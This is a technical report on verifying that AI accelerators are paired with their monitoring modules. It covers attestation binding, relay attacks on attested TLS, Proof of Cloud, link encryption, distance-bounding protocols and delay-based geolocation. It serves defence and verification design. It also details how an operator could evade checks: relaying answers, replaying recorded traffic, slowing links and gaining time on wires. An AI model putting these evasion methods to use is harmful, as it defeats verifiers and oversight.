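An operator who can't copy a module's key can still relay the module's answers, because a signature doesn't show which connection carried them. TEE.fail reports passing Nvidia's checks with a borrowed attestation. The usual defence is binding, which means including in the signed message something that is true only of the right connection.

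### Binding an answer to its connection

In the simplest check, the module signs a nonce and a report. A bound answer covers more:

signature = Sign(*k*, nonce + report + accelerator's ID + session value + data digest)

The accelerator's ID specifies the partner. Both ends derive the session value from the secret they agreed on for this session. The data digest is a hash of everything they have sent each other so far, which stops anyone from attaching the answer to a different exchange.

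Suppose the operator puts a device, X, between accelerator A and a distant module M. If X opens one session with A and another with M, the two sessions have different secrets and therefore different session values. M signs the value from its session with X, but A checks the signature against the value from its own session with X, so the check fails.

X can still relay the encrypted messages unchanged, so A and M share one genuine session. Only the extra delay or an inspection would then reveal that M is in another building.

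Binding also requires an accelerator that keeps its session secret from the operator. If ordinary server software opens the session for an accelerator that has no key, the operator can give the session value to any machine.

The verifier has to check the parts of an answer together. In a draft for the IETF, Reddy (2026) warns that checking a machine's attestation and its signing key independently can allow relays or substituted keys. The attestation and the key may both be genuine but belong to different machines.

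### Relay attacks on attested TLS

The best evidence on how binding fails comes from TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. In attested TLS, a server sends signed evidence about its hardware and software so the client can check the machine before trusting it with secrets. Several designs send this evidence during the handshake, the opening exchange in which client and server agree on keys.

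Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, used ProVerif to examine seven methods of binding the evidence to the handshake. ProVerif, like Tamarin, is an automated tool that searches for attacks on a protocol. A follow-up IETF draft, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), lists who used each method.

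| | Value included in the evidence | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client's TLS nonce | Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, at first |
| 2 | Client's attestation nonce, sent for this purpose | – |
| 3 | Early exporter, a value computed from the client's opening message | – |
| 4 | Server's public key | – |
| 5 | 2 and 3 together | – |
| 6 | 2 and 4 together | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated design |
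| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 together | A proposed IETF standard |

They found relay attacks against all seven. When the evidence contains only a nonce, the attacker forwards it to a genuine machine and passes back the evidence that machine produces, without stealing anything. When the evidence also contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key.

The security goal in the analysis is simple. Suppose the client accepts a piece of evidence *e* in a session with secret *x*, and the server produced *e* in a session with secret *y*. Then the binding is sound if

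*x* = *y*

in every possible run of the protocol. Sardar and colleagues tested this for three secrets:

- Level 1: the shared secret from the Diffie-Hellman exchange.
- Level 2: the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages.
- Level 3: the key that encrypts the client's actual data.

Each level implies the ones before it. None of the designs reached even level 1, according to *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message Sardar (2026) sent to an IETF mailing list. The genuine machine produces its evidence before anyone has authenticated the server, and the evidence contains nothing that depends on the session's shared secret. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's design without formal methods and missed the relay attacks.

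The flaw in Cocos AI, a system for confidential AI computing, is tracked as CVE-2026-33697 and has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, it affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, even though the developers completely redesigned their attested TLS in version 0.7.0. The attacker must first extract the server's temporary private key, for instance through physical access or a side channel. That would be harder for an outsider than for an operator evading verification, who already has the server.

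The attacker might also guess the key. Sardar and colleagues point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return poor random numbers while reporting success. They don't claim that this exposed any attested TLS product, but software that uses such numbers to make keys could make predictable keys. A module should therefore have its own random number generator.

Sardar and colleagues also compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is less useful to a verifier, who has to expect physical attacks, because the physical attack TEE.fail has no score.

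The analysis covers only handshakes in which only the server proves its identity, and it leaves out keys shared in advance. A paired module and accelerator would authenticate in both directions, perhaps with a shared secret, so the attacks may not work against them. A reviewer should still ask which secret ties the module's evidence to the session, and whether the same secret protects the licences and readings.

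### Repairs and responses

Sardar and colleagues proposed a new binding value and a change to the message in which the server proves its identity. These changes reach level 2, which is not enough because the level 2 key protects only the end of the client's handshake. They doubt that any attestation sent during the handshake can reach level 3 on its own.

They therefore recommend attesting just after the handshake, when both ends have their final keys. A long-lived connection needs repeated attestation anyway, so they see little reason to build a separate mechanism into the handshake. Sardar co-authored a rival proposal for attesting after the handshake, and so has a stake in the argument, but several of the affected developers have acknowledged the flaws.

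Cocos AI accepted the findings in a published technical response and set out a plan to fix its design. In July 2026, the Confidential Computing Consortium's implementation was archived and the proposed IETF standard was withdrawn by its authors. Privasys, another developer, switched to attestation after the handshake in September. According to Sardar and colleagues, Contrast and Meta's system were both still vulnerable that month.

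A successor to the withdrawn standard keeps the early attestation, changes the binding value and adds a later round. Sardar and colleagues object that the new value still contains no shared secret. SC Magazine UK reports that SEAT, the IETF group responsible, is bringing formal verification into its work.

In TLSLatch, the system described in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), the server attests that its half of the key exchange came from inside the protected machine, and the client withholds its data until it has verified this. A module could likewise withhold a licence until the accelerator's evidence passes verification.

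*TEE Anchor* relies on ownership instead, arguing that if a client can confirm that a machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation, where physical attacks are infeasible, nobody can steal the key that a relay needs. This is a reasonable defence for a bank's customers, but a verifier may suspect the organisation itself.

### Proof of Cloud

*Proof of Cloud*, by Rezabek and colleagues, develops the idea of verifying where a machine is as well as the machine itself. It starts from a relay that they call a mix-and-match proxy attack, in which a dishonest host runs a protected virtual machine on its own hardware but forwards all TPM requests to an honest machine in a reputable data centre. The verifier receives a genuine attestation from one machine and a genuine TPM statement from the other, and treats both as describing the same machine.

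Their defence combines two roots of trust, meaning two parties whose keys the verifier accepts as a starting point. The processor's maker vouches for the processor, and the cloud provider vouches for the TPMs in its own servers. In the stronger version of the design:

1. When the server starts, its hardware records measurements of the firmware and hypervisor in the physical TPM.
2. A virtual TPM, implemented in software, creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match an approved configuration.
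3. The physical TPM signs a digest of that key, and the protected virtual machine puts the key's hash into its own attestation.
4. The verifier checks both chains of certificates, the hash, and whether the two sets of measurements agree.

If the host forwards a statement from a TPM with a different key, the hash doesn't match. The measurements alone can't identify a machine, because two servers with the same software produce the same values. The verifier has to identify it by the provider's certificate and a unique ID in the processor's attestation. The example operator probably has thousands of identical servers, so its verifier would also need a record of which processor belongs with which TPM.

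Rezabek and colleagues proved that their design is as secure as an ideal machine that can attest to its own location, provided the attacker controls only the host's software.

In a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel processors, each operation was timed 500 times. A statement from the virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds, the processor's attestation about 0.05 seconds, and the comparison about 0.2 seconds, for a reported total of roughly 0.6 seconds. The reported times are higher for a physical TPM (0.55 seconds) and a local bare-metal server (1.1 seconds), which would bring the total to about 1.85 seconds. Either total is short enough for an hourly check but far too long to show how close the machine is.

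### When the owner is the suspect

The design treats the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider caught tampering with its own servers would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. They trust the provider to issue correct certificates for its TPMs and exclude physical tampering.

Neither assumption holds for the example operator, which owns the data centre and is also the suspect. It could certify a TPM at an undeclared site as belonging to a declared one, or open a server and attack the hardware directly. Rezabek and colleagues say that if the TPM binding fails, the verifier still has the processor's ordinary protection, but an operator with physical access can attack that too, as TEE.fail showed.

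A provider under orders from its government may not be restrained by concern for its reputation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, mentions US national security letters, which demand records from a company and forbid it to tell its customers. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The letters show that a provider can be legally required to keep secrets from its customers, though a demand for records is very different from an order to tamper with servers.

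The assumption is more plausible when the suspect is a tenant. If an AI company rents accelerators from a provider in a third country, the provider can vouch for where the accelerators are, and the company can't open the servers. The verifier should still ask how much of the provider's income comes from that company.

Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could vouch for hardware on an owner's premises, using tamper-evident enclosures and records of intrusions. Under a treaty, the verifier could be that authority, and its inspectors would install a certified TPM in each server and seal the case. But that TPM would be an external module, so the verifier would again need to know that it stays in its server.

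### Registers of approved machines

A register lists the machines that someone has vouched for, and it is only as reliable as whoever makes the entries. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets an owner sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. A factory reset gives the processor a new identity and voids the old endorsement, which helps after a key has leaked. The tools for making these endorsements had not shipped when *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared. The endorsement is useful to the owner's customers, but a verifier can't rely on it when the owner is the one suspected of evasion.

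An alliance also called Proof of Cloud instead uses human witnesses to confirm that particular hardware is under a particular provider's control. The alliance plans to add the TPM method described above and then continuous monitoring, but so far it uses only the witnesses. They have to check each processor separately, so the method scales badly.

Of these schemes, using witnesses is the closest to treaty inspection. Inspectors already have to watch the example operator pair modules with accelerators, so they could fill in the register at the same time. Each entry would list the module's public key, the accelerator's ID and their location.

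Rezabek and colleagues propose a public register of keys to expose duplicates. If a host copies a saved virtual machine that already contains a signing key, the two machines have the same identity, and the second registration reveals the duplicate. A verifier can use a register to detect unknown modules and conflicting entries, but not a relay, because the module that answers is registered.

### What an interposer can do

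An operator can leave the right module in place but still interfere with what it receives. How much encryption helps depends on the kind of interference. The table assumes authenticated encryption, which hides messages and reveals changes to them, with keys the operator doesn't have.

| The interposer | Example | Does encryption stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Listens | Learns which parts of memory the module is sampling | Yes, apart from the size and timing of messages |
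| Blocks | Drops a command to stop the accelerator | No |
| Alters | Changes a report of training into a report of idleness | Yes, because the receiver rejects the message |
| Shows selected traffic | Lets the module see only the permitted part of the work | Only if all traffic has to use the encrypted link |

Encryption without authentication can let an attacker change messages. In AES counter mode, a common method, the sender combines each bit of the message with a bit from a secret stream, so flipping an encrypted bit flips the same bit of the message. If the operator knows that a certain bit is 1 for training and 0 for idle, it can change the report without knowing the key. AES-GCM, the version that Petrie and Aarne consider, adds a tag that no longer matches after such a change. The device must never reuse a nonce with the same key, because even one repeat can let an attacker work out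 key material.

Encryption cannot prevent an interposer from blocking messages, so the accelerator has to need a fresh licence to continue running, rather than run until it receives a stop command that the interposer could block. Message numbers and a regular heartbeat, as in SPDM, reveal missing messages.

The hardest problem is an operator who lets the module see only selected traffic, because the interposer may not need to break any of the link's protections. If the accelerator has a second connection that the module doesn't watch, the operator can send the prohibited work that way. Message numbers can show that something is missing from the encrypted link, but they can't reveal data that was never sent over it.

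### Encrypting links between accelerators

In a large training job, much of the evidence is in the traffic between accelerators. Petrie and Aarne propose that the operator declare in advance which devices will send data to which. Each guarantee processor then makes a random key for its outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, to the approved recipients. The designer can require outside approval of each cluster before it starts, which would give the verifier a map of the connections.

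Each sender uses one key for all its recipients, because AI jobs often send the same data to many accelerators. Anyone who breaks into one recipient can therefore forge messages from every device that sends to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past traffic with a private key, which the recipients don't have. Switches that process data in transit, as some of Nvidia's do, would also need guarantee processors, because they would have to decrypt the data first.

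Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost by assuming 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so the share of its computing power needed is

share = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

Encrypting all NVLink traffic would take about 3%, and encrypting PCIe traffic would take about 0.5%. Encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory would take about 11%. For the example operator, 3% is equivalent to 3,000 accelerators, or $90 million. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption more efficiently and add very little delay.

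Authenticating only a random sample of the data takes less computation. Every block carries a tag, but only some of the tags are real, and the recipient checks a random selection of the real ones. Suppose 1% of tags are real and the recipient checks a tenth of them. An interposer that alters one block has a 0.1% chance of being caught, while one that alters 5,000 has a 99.3% chance. Sampling therefore suits bulk data, but the devices should authenticate every licence, nonce and report. Sampling also leaves the data readable to anyone on the link.

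### Beside the data path or on it

An interposer can falsify the readings of a module beside the data path, such as a server management module, without disturbing the accelerator's job.

In Petrie and Aarne's "interlock" design, by contrast, data and instructions can enter the accelerator only through the module. If an interposer between the module and the accelerator drops or changes the traffic, the job is likely to fail or give wrong results. The module also doesn't need to rely on the accelerator's internal reports, because it monitors the accelerator's inputs and outputs.

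A module on the data path has to keep up with the full speed of the link, and its designers may have to upgrade it for each new generation of accelerators. If it breaks, the accelerator is cut off. A module beside the path can stay the same for years, and the accelerator can keep running while a technician replaces it. One compromise is to let the module read from a buffer on the data path while other hardware does the encryption.

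A replacement network card is on only one of the accelerator's data paths. NVLink traffic inside a rack bypasses it, and training data and saved models travel over a separate network with its own switches. An operator could therefore run a prohibited job inside one rack with almost none of the job's traffic passing through the card. The verifier would have to monitor the other paths too, or accept that the card can only detect work spread over several racks.

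A sensor beside the path is still useful as a cross-check. If the network card reports that an accelerator is idle while the sensor shows it drawing full power, one of them is wrong. To avoid such a mismatch, a cheating operator has to falsify both readings consistently.

### How much a relay has to carry

Where the module sits also affects how hard a relay is. For 10,000 hidden accelerators that use distant modules, the table compares Petrie and Aarne's peak rates for a fast network card and for NVLink with an illustrative one-kilobyte signed answer.

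| What the relay carries | Per accelerator | For 10,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| One answer a day | 1 kilobyte a day | 10 megabytes a day |
| One answer a second | 1 kilobyte per second | 10 megabytes per second |
| All network card traffic | 100 gigabytes per second | 1 million gigabytes per second |
| All NVLink traffic | 900 gigabytes per second | 9 million gigabytes per second |

An ordinary office internet connection could relay all 10,000 answers every second. Relaying the network card traffic at full speed would take a separate 800-gigabit line for each accelerator, and 10,000 such lines between two buildings would be expensive and hard to hide from an inspector. NVLink traffic would be even harder to relay, and the longer cables would slow the job down.

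The relay only has to carry all this data if the module's answer depends on all of it. If the module signs a hash that other equipment has calculated, the operator can calculate the hash locally and send 32 bytes. The module should calculate the digest itself, using a secret key that never leaves it. If it samples the traffic, it should choose the samples after the data has arrived. Otherwise the operator can forward only the sampled parts, and a 1% sample would cut the network card traffic to 1 gigabyte per second.

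The operator could also feed the module a recording of permitted work instead of using a relay. An hour of network card traffic at full speed takes up 360 terabytes, which a data centre can manage. Encryption with fresh session keys makes old recordings useless, but an accelerator without a key can't encrypt its traffic this way. The operator could instead generate permitted traffic live on another accelerator, but it would need one extra accelerator for each one it hides.

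An operator could also reduce the load by slowing the link down. PCIe devices, for example, automatically fall back to a lower speed when a connection is poor, and an operator could cause this deliberately. The module should report any drop below the agreed speed, and the verifier should treat a link that stays slow as a fault that requires inspection.

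## Measuring whether the module is beside the chip

Answers sent through a relay arrive later than answers from a module next to the accelerator, even if the relay forwards them perfectly. Distance bounding uses this delay by having one device time the other's answer, which gives an upper limit on the distance between them. This can catch a relay that session keys can't, one that carries genuine messages between accelerator A and its true partner M in different buildings.

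### From delay to distance

Suppose the timing device receives an answer *t* seconds after it sends a challenge, and the answering device spent *p* of those seconds preparing the answer. In the remaining time, the signal travelled there and back at speed *v*. The distance between the devices is therefore at most

*v* × (*t* − *p*) / 2

Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, use the same formula for contactless cards. The formula gives an upper limit on distance because detours and waiting can only add to the time. Light travels 0.3 metres per nanosecond in air and about 0.2 in fibre, so each microsecond of unexplained round-trip time means the module could be about 100 metres further away by fibre. The accuracy a designer needs depends on where the module has to be.

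| Module must be in the accelerator's | Greatest distance | Unexplained time allowed, in fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Server | 0.5 metres | 5 nanoseconds |
| Rack | 2 metres | 20 nanoseconds |
| Hall | 100 metres | 1 microsecond |
| Site | 1 kilometre | 10 microseconds |

The designer should be cautious about both *v* and *p*. The operator may have a faster medium than the designer assumed. A microwave link between two buildings carries signals at almost the speed of light, which raises the limit from 100 metres per microsecond to 150. Systems that time sound are especially vulnerable to this, because an attacker can forward the sound by radio, which travels about a million times faster. In *So Near and Yet So Far*, Clulow, Hancke and colleagues (2006) therefore recommend a medium as close to the speed of light as possible, and warn that this limits the use of wires and optical fibre.

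The operator may also be able to speed up the answering device. If A normally takes 10 microseconds to prepare an answer and the operator gets it to answer in 9, the microsecond saved offsets the round-trip delay of 100 metres of fibre. Treating *p* as zero is safest, but the resulting limit is only useful if the device answers almost instantly.

### Timing one bit at a time

No device can compute a signature in a few nanoseconds. Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, solved this by keeping the cryptography out of the timed part:

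1. Each device chooses a random string of *n* bits.
2. The timing device sends one bit of its string, and the other device immediately returns one bit of its own. They do this *n* times, and the timing device times every round.
3. The answering device signs both strings, or authenticates them with a shared key.

A relay doesn't have time to forward each challenge bit to a distant module and wait for the reply, so it has to collect the replies in advance by sending the module guessed challenges. The module signs the challenges it received, so the relay succeeds only if it guessed all n bits correctly, which has probability (1/2)ⁿ.

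The answering device might also cheat by sending its random bits before the challenges arrive. To prevent this, a second version requires the device to commit to a secret string beforehand and combine each challenge bit with the next bit of that string.

Hancke and Kuhn's protocol needs no signature at the end. The two devices share a key *K*, exchange nonces, and calculate two rows of *n* bits from the key and nonces. For each challenge bit, the answering device returns the next bit from the first row if that bit is 0, or from the second row if it is 1. It then deletes the bit it didn't use. Looking up one stored bit takes only a few logic gates.

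A relay can again question the module in advance with guessed challenges. Half the time the guess is right, and the relay has the correct reply. The other half of the time, the module has deleted the bit the relay needs, so the relay has to guess the reply, which works half the time. Its chance of surviving one round is

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4

Both devices should contribute a nonce. Otherwise the operator could run the protocol with the module twice, using opposite challenges, and collect both rows.

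| | Brands and Chaum | Hancke and Kuhn |
|---|---|---|
| Relay's chance per round | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Relay's chance over 32 rounds | 1 in 4.3 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Rounds needed for 1 in 4.3 billion | 32 | 78 |

Extra rounds take very little time, so the difference matters less than it seems. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a relay passing may be low enough if the relay has to pass every day and a single failure triggers an inspection. But if the operator could blame failures on a bad connection and try 1,000 times a day, a relay would pass about once every ten days. The verifier should therefore limit retries as well as choose a suitable number of rounds.

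Hancke and Kuhn's protocol also tolerates transmission errors better. The timing device can accept a few wrong bits, as long as it requires clearly more than three-quarters of all the bits to be correct. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) still describes the protocol as one of the canonical designs.

Hancke and Kuhn designed their distance-bounding protocol for radio. Drimer and Murdoch adapted it to the wired contact between a bank card and a payment terminal in *Relay attacks on card payment* (2007). Their version limits how far the card can be from the terminal to a few metres or less, and the card doesn't need a fast clock. According to their full paper, *Keep your enemies close*, it should work on any wired link whose two ends share a clock signal and take turns sending.

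They had good reason to build it, having already relayed a payment through a live shop terminal using off-the-shelf parts, with the consent of the merchant and the cardholder. In laboratory tests with other card readers, the relay still worked after they added a three-second delay, long enough for light to travel 450,000 kilometres and back.

### Four frauds and who commits them

Researchers distinguish four frauds against distance bounding. They usually assume the attacker doesn't own the devices, so the table restates each fraud for an operator who does.

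| Fraud | Usual meaning | The operator's version | Does timing stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia fraud | A third party relays between two honest devices | The operator relays between A and a distant M, both working as designed | Yes |
| Distance fraud | A distant device answers early to seem closer | The operator has altered the answering device, or knows its key | Only if every reply depends on a challenge the device can't predict |
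| Terrorist fraud | A distant device helps a nearby accomplice without giving away its long-term key | The operator has the answering device send its replies for one session to equipment on site | Not with Hancke and Kuhn's protocol |
| Distance hijacking | A distant device passes off an honest neighbour's quick replies as its own | The operator uses the quick replies of another accelerator's module | Only if the quick replies depend on the answering device's own key |

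"Honest" here describes the device, not its owner. If M's casing is intact, M follows its design even if its owner is cheating. An operator who has broken into neither device is therefore limited to mafia fraud, which distance bounding was designed to stop.

The other three frauds require the attacker to control the answering device. Hancke and Kuhn assume that this device has no accomplice closer to the timing device. Clulow and colleagues exclude such accomplices because a dishonest device can always give an accomplice all its keys, which amounts to cloning.

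Distance hijacking deserves more attention in a data centre than elsewhere because honest modules are a metre away in every direction. In Brands and Chaum's basic protocol, the quick replies are random bits, and only the final message identifies the device that claims them. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the replies come from the shared key, so a neighbouring module with a different key would give wrong replies.

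### Which device does the timing

If accelerator A is gated, it can time module M's replies and refuse a licence if they are slow. This is the stronger arrangement, since A stops without anyone having to interpret a report. But A's maker has to build in the timing circuit, and the verifier has to trust it.

Alternatively, M can time A. M then needs the precise clock, which suits a purpose-built device, but A still has to answer quickly. If A's reply passes through firmware or a driver, its timing may vary by several microseconds, equivalent to the delay from several hundred metres of fibre. To reply quickly, A needs a small circuit next to the connection, with access to A's secret.

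If A has no key, a quick reply only shows that something near M replied. The operator could wire a cheap chip to M and leave A out of the exchange. The same is true if A has a key but the operator has extracted it.

*On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) makes the related objection that distance identifies a device only if no other device is in range. The 72 accelerators in an NVL72 rack are all within about two metres of each other, so even timing accurate to 20 nanoseconds wouldn't distinguish A from its neighbours. The pair key therefore has to identify A, and the timing limits how far away A can be.

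### Why signatures are too slow

Parno considered distance bounding as a defence against the cuckoo attack in 2008 and judged it infeasible. TPMs then took half a second or more to identify themselves, enough time for light to circle the Earth about four times, and the delay varied considerably, even on a single chip.

Fink, Sherman and colleagues (2011), in *Catching the Cuckoo*, tried to get around this by timing many signatures together. They had in mind a public kiosk, such as a voting machine, whose user carries a smart card. The card requests a series of signed statements from the kiosk's TPM and compares the total time with earlier measurements from an honest kiosk. In their tests, 200 statements took about 149 seconds, or roughly 0.74 seconds each.

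Fink and colleagues used the variation in their measurements to calculate that an extra delay of 0.82 milliseconds over the whole series would be detectable at 95% confidence. A relay would need a link of 14.8 gigabits per second to forward 1.5 megabytes of messages within that time. They argued that this ruled out wireless links and would force the attacker to use a cable, which a simple inspection of the kiosk would reveal.

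Neither part of that argument helps much in a data centre. The network cards that Petrie and Aarne consider carry 800 gigabits per second, 54 times what the relay needs, and one more cable would probably go unnoticed. Fink and colleagues also timed the TPM and the smart card separately and never tested a complete relay. The TPM's times fell into clusters 4 milliseconds apart, a gap about five times the delay they hoped to detect. They based the calculation on the largest clusters and acknowledged that false alarms were likely.

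*On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* says that signing times, even on newer and faster hardware, still vary too much for distance bounding, which tolerates errors of only a few nanoseconds. *simTPM* (2019) proposes putting a TPM in a phone's SIM card. The card times a reply from the phone's first boot code, and the paper considers a limit of 721 microseconds. If the reply took no time to prepare, that limit would allow 72 kilometres of fibre between the card and the phone.

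### The ProximiTEE experiment

*ProximiTEE* (Dhar, Puddu and colleagues, 2018) leaves signatures out of the timed exchange. Its system, which is from Puddu's thesis and was mentioned in the section on pairing, uses a small device attached to a computer to check that an SGX enclave is nearby. This is the closest published experiment to a module timing an accelerator.

The prototype is a USB 3.0 development board with a 200-megahertz processor and about 3,800 lines of code, most of them in an encryption library. It works like this:

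1. The device verifies the enclave's attestation and opens an encrypted session with it.
2. It sends the enclave a random number, *r*.
3. The enclave returns *r* + 1, and the device records how long this took.
4. After 50 rounds, the device accepts the enclave if at least 30% of the replies, or 15, were correct and arrived within 186 microseconds.

Adding one to a number is much faster than signing, and only the enclave has the session key. The researchers ran 20 million rounds, some with a local enclave and some with a simulated relay to a second computer.

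| | Local enclave | Simulated relay |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply time | 185 microseconds | 264 microseconds |
| Range of 95% of replies | 150 to 200 microseconds | 209 to 650 microseconds |
| Chance of passing | 0.999999977 | 3.55 × 10⁻³⁴ |

The simulation gave the attacker several advantages:

- Only a one-metre Ethernet cable separated the two computers.
- The attacker's computer had its answers ready in advance, so it spent no time calculating.
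- The attacker kept the network queues full, which had cut the delay of a simple test message from about 380 microseconds to 153.
- The attacker's network hardware was infinitely fast. To simulate this, the researchers halved the network delays they had measured.

Honest pairs would fail the test rarely enough for it to suit a large fleet. If the example operator's 100,000 pairs each ran the test once a day, fewer than one honest pair a year would fail.

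The relay result needs more caution because the reported chance of a relay passing, 3.55 × 10⁻³⁴, is too small to have been observed directly and must have been calculated from the chances of single rounds. If the rounds are independent, it corresponds to about 1 relayed reply in 1,100 arriving on time. If better equipment got 1 reply in 10 through on time, a relay would pass about once in 13,500 attempts. If it got 1 in 3 through, a relay would pass about three times out of four.

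The prototype detects a relay almost entirely by the time that ordinary network hardware and software take to handle a message. Distance accounts for almost none of the relay's extra 79 microseconds, since a signal travels along a one-metre cable and back in about 10 nanoseconds. An operator could therefore realistically make the relay harder to detect by using better equipment.

Dhar and colleagues set out to stop a weaker attacker, who controls the target computer's software but can't touch its hardware, and so can't change its network card. Puddu also excludes custom wiring that connects the device to several computers, and anyone quickly moving it back and forth between two machines. An evading operator could do all of these things.

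### Machines in the same rack

Puddu distinguishes a relay over the internet, which the prototype was mainly meant to stop, from a relay to another machine in the same rack. The experiment also covers the same-rack relay if the machines use ordinary Ethernet, since the simulated attacker was only a metre away.

It doesn't cover InfiniBand, a faster type of network common in AI clusters, which can deliver a message in as little as 7 microseconds. The enclave took 6 to 10 microseconds to prepare a reply, or up to 20 on a fully loaded machine, and the USB connection's own timing varied by 10 to 20 microseconds. A 7-microsecond delay is too small to detect within that variation, so Puddu concludes that the prototype can't stop every relay between neighbouring machines. Puddu suggests using a faster device, such as a programmable chip on a PCIe card, which can respond in about a microsecond.

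For Puddu, such short relays are usually less harmful, because an attacker rarely gains much by moving an enclave to the next machine. They matter a great deal to a treaty verifier, because the hidden accelerator B could be in the same rack as A, and the operator would gain a whole unlicensed chip.

### Checking again while the machine runs

After the first test, the device keeps sending challenges, about 83 a second in Puddu's evaluation. If a reply takes 205 microseconds or longer, the device temporarily stops forwarding data. If two replies within the same recent period are that late, it ends the connection. A module could use this method to detect that someone had moved it or put a relay on the link after a successful test.

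The published error rates for this part don't seem to fit together. Puddu's calculation of false alarms implies that about 1.3% of honest replies take 205 microseconds or longer. At 83 challenges a second, that is about one late reply every second, yet Puddu estimates only two minutes of downtime in ten years. A designer copying the method should measure the late replies again and set the limits from the results.

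### A perfect imitation passes

A perfect imitation of an enclave passes any proximity test, as does a cloned module beside its accelerator. An attacker can run such an imitation in software on the target computer with an attestation key extracted from any SGX processor, as long as Intel hasn't revoked the key.

Dhar and colleagues address this with the second version described earlier, in which the computer starts from the attached device and an enclave stores a shared secret before the normal operating system loads. This version assumes that the UEFI firmware is trustworthy and that the computer's owner presses a button on the device to confirm a real restart. In a data centre under verification, the operator controls both the firmware and the button, so an inspector would have to be present, as for any other pairing.

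*On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* also objects that the approach relies on the attached device staying intact in an untrusted environment. Using a tamper-protected module partly addresses this, because it is designed for that environment, but its clock and timing circuit then have to be inside the enclosure with its keys.

### Gaining time on a wire

An operator can also try to win back some of the time that a relay costs. Clulow and colleagues describe several ways to do this on radio links:

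- Early guess: the answering device guesses the last bits of a challenge and starts to reply before they arrive. A guess of one bit is right half the time and gains up to two bit periods.
- Early detection: the relay decides whether a bit is 0 or 1 from the first part of the signal, without waiting for the rest.
- Late commit: the relay starts to send a bit before it knows the value, and makes up for this with a stronger signal at the end.
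- Overclocking: the operator runs the answering device's clock faster than normal.

Early guessing requires a dishonest answering device, so an intact module wouldn't do it. The other three can work against honest devices. They matter most when messages are long, because an attacker can then save more time. Clulow and colleagues give the example of a small wireless sensor that sends 38,400 bits per second. Each bit lasts 26 microseconds, in which light travels 7.8 kilometres.

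Drimer and Murdoch say the same criticisms apply to wired links. On a bank card's contact, early detection and late commit could gain an attacker 37 microseconds in each direction, enough to hide 11 kilometres of distance. Running the card's clock 1% fast would save 1 millisecond on a 100-millisecond calculation. In some payment messages, an attacker could also have the terminal send the unpredictable part first, gaining about 27 milliseconds before the message ended. A challenge should therefore come at the end of its message, in a format the operator can't change.

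Bits on a modern computer link are much shorter. At ProximiTEE's USB speed of 5 gigabits per second, a bit lasts 0.2 nanoseconds, so gaining half a bit's time in each direction would hide only about 2 centimetres of cable. But ProximiTEE's headers and authentication codes add about 80 bytes to each packet, which take 128 nanoseconds to send. A relay that avoided waiting for those bytes once per round trip could hide about 13 metres of cable.

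However, a high data rate doesn't guarantee short signals. Wi-Fi and mobile networks send many slow signals side by side, and Leu warns in a thesis on secure radio ranging that these long signals give an attacker more time for early detection and late commit. Wired links that use error correction, such as the newest versions of PCIe, have a similar problem because the receiver must collect a block of data before checking any of it.

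Some later attacks on radio ranging are less relevant to wires. Car keys and phones with ultra-wideband radio send very short pulses and look for the first of several echoes to find the shortest path. An attacker can add pulses that the receiver mistakes for an earlier arrival. A receiver on a direct cable doesn't need this search, so a designer should leave it out.

### What to build into the link

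Clulow and colleagues recommend single-bit messages, the shortest possible pulse for each bit, and a protocol that tolerates errors. The ordinary data link between a module and an accelerator follows none of these recommendations well. A better design would add a separate pair of wires for timing, with a small circuit at each end that only runs Hancke and Kuhn's exchange. These circuits need access to the pair key. Otherwise, an operator could put the timing circuit in one place and the working accelerator in another. With replies timed to within 20 nanoseconds, the module would have to be in the same rack as the accelerator.

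This requires new accelerators. With existing ones, a retrofitted module can at best time replies from firmware, and only if the firmware can keep a key secret. Inspectors could record the shortest of many reply times when they pair M with A, and M could later report any lasting increase. The shortest time is more useful than the average because ordinary disturbances only make replies slower.

The operator might try to inflate the recorded time, for example by keeping the machine busy during the measurement. In Puddu's tests, a fully loaded machine took up to 10 microseconds longer to prepare a reply. An extra 10 microseconds in the recorded time would later hide a kilometre of fibre. Inspectors should therefore measure an idle machine and compare the result with those from identical pairs in the same data centre.

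## Checking location over long distances by network delay

A verifier can also time a module's replies over the ordinary internet from hundreds of kilometres away. This is much coarser than distance bounding on a short link, but it needs no new timing circuits in the accelerator. Most of the research is about smuggling, where a government wants to know whether an exported accelerator has ended up in a forbidden country.

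The verifier sets up servers, called landmarks, at known places. A landmark sends the device a nonce and times how long the signed answer takes to come back. As in distance bounding, if the round trip takes time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the device is at most *v* × *t* / 2 away. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the device is within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark.

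The device's signing time counts as travel time, and each millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the limit. The device therefore has to sign within a few milliseconds, which rules out the slow TPMs described earlier.

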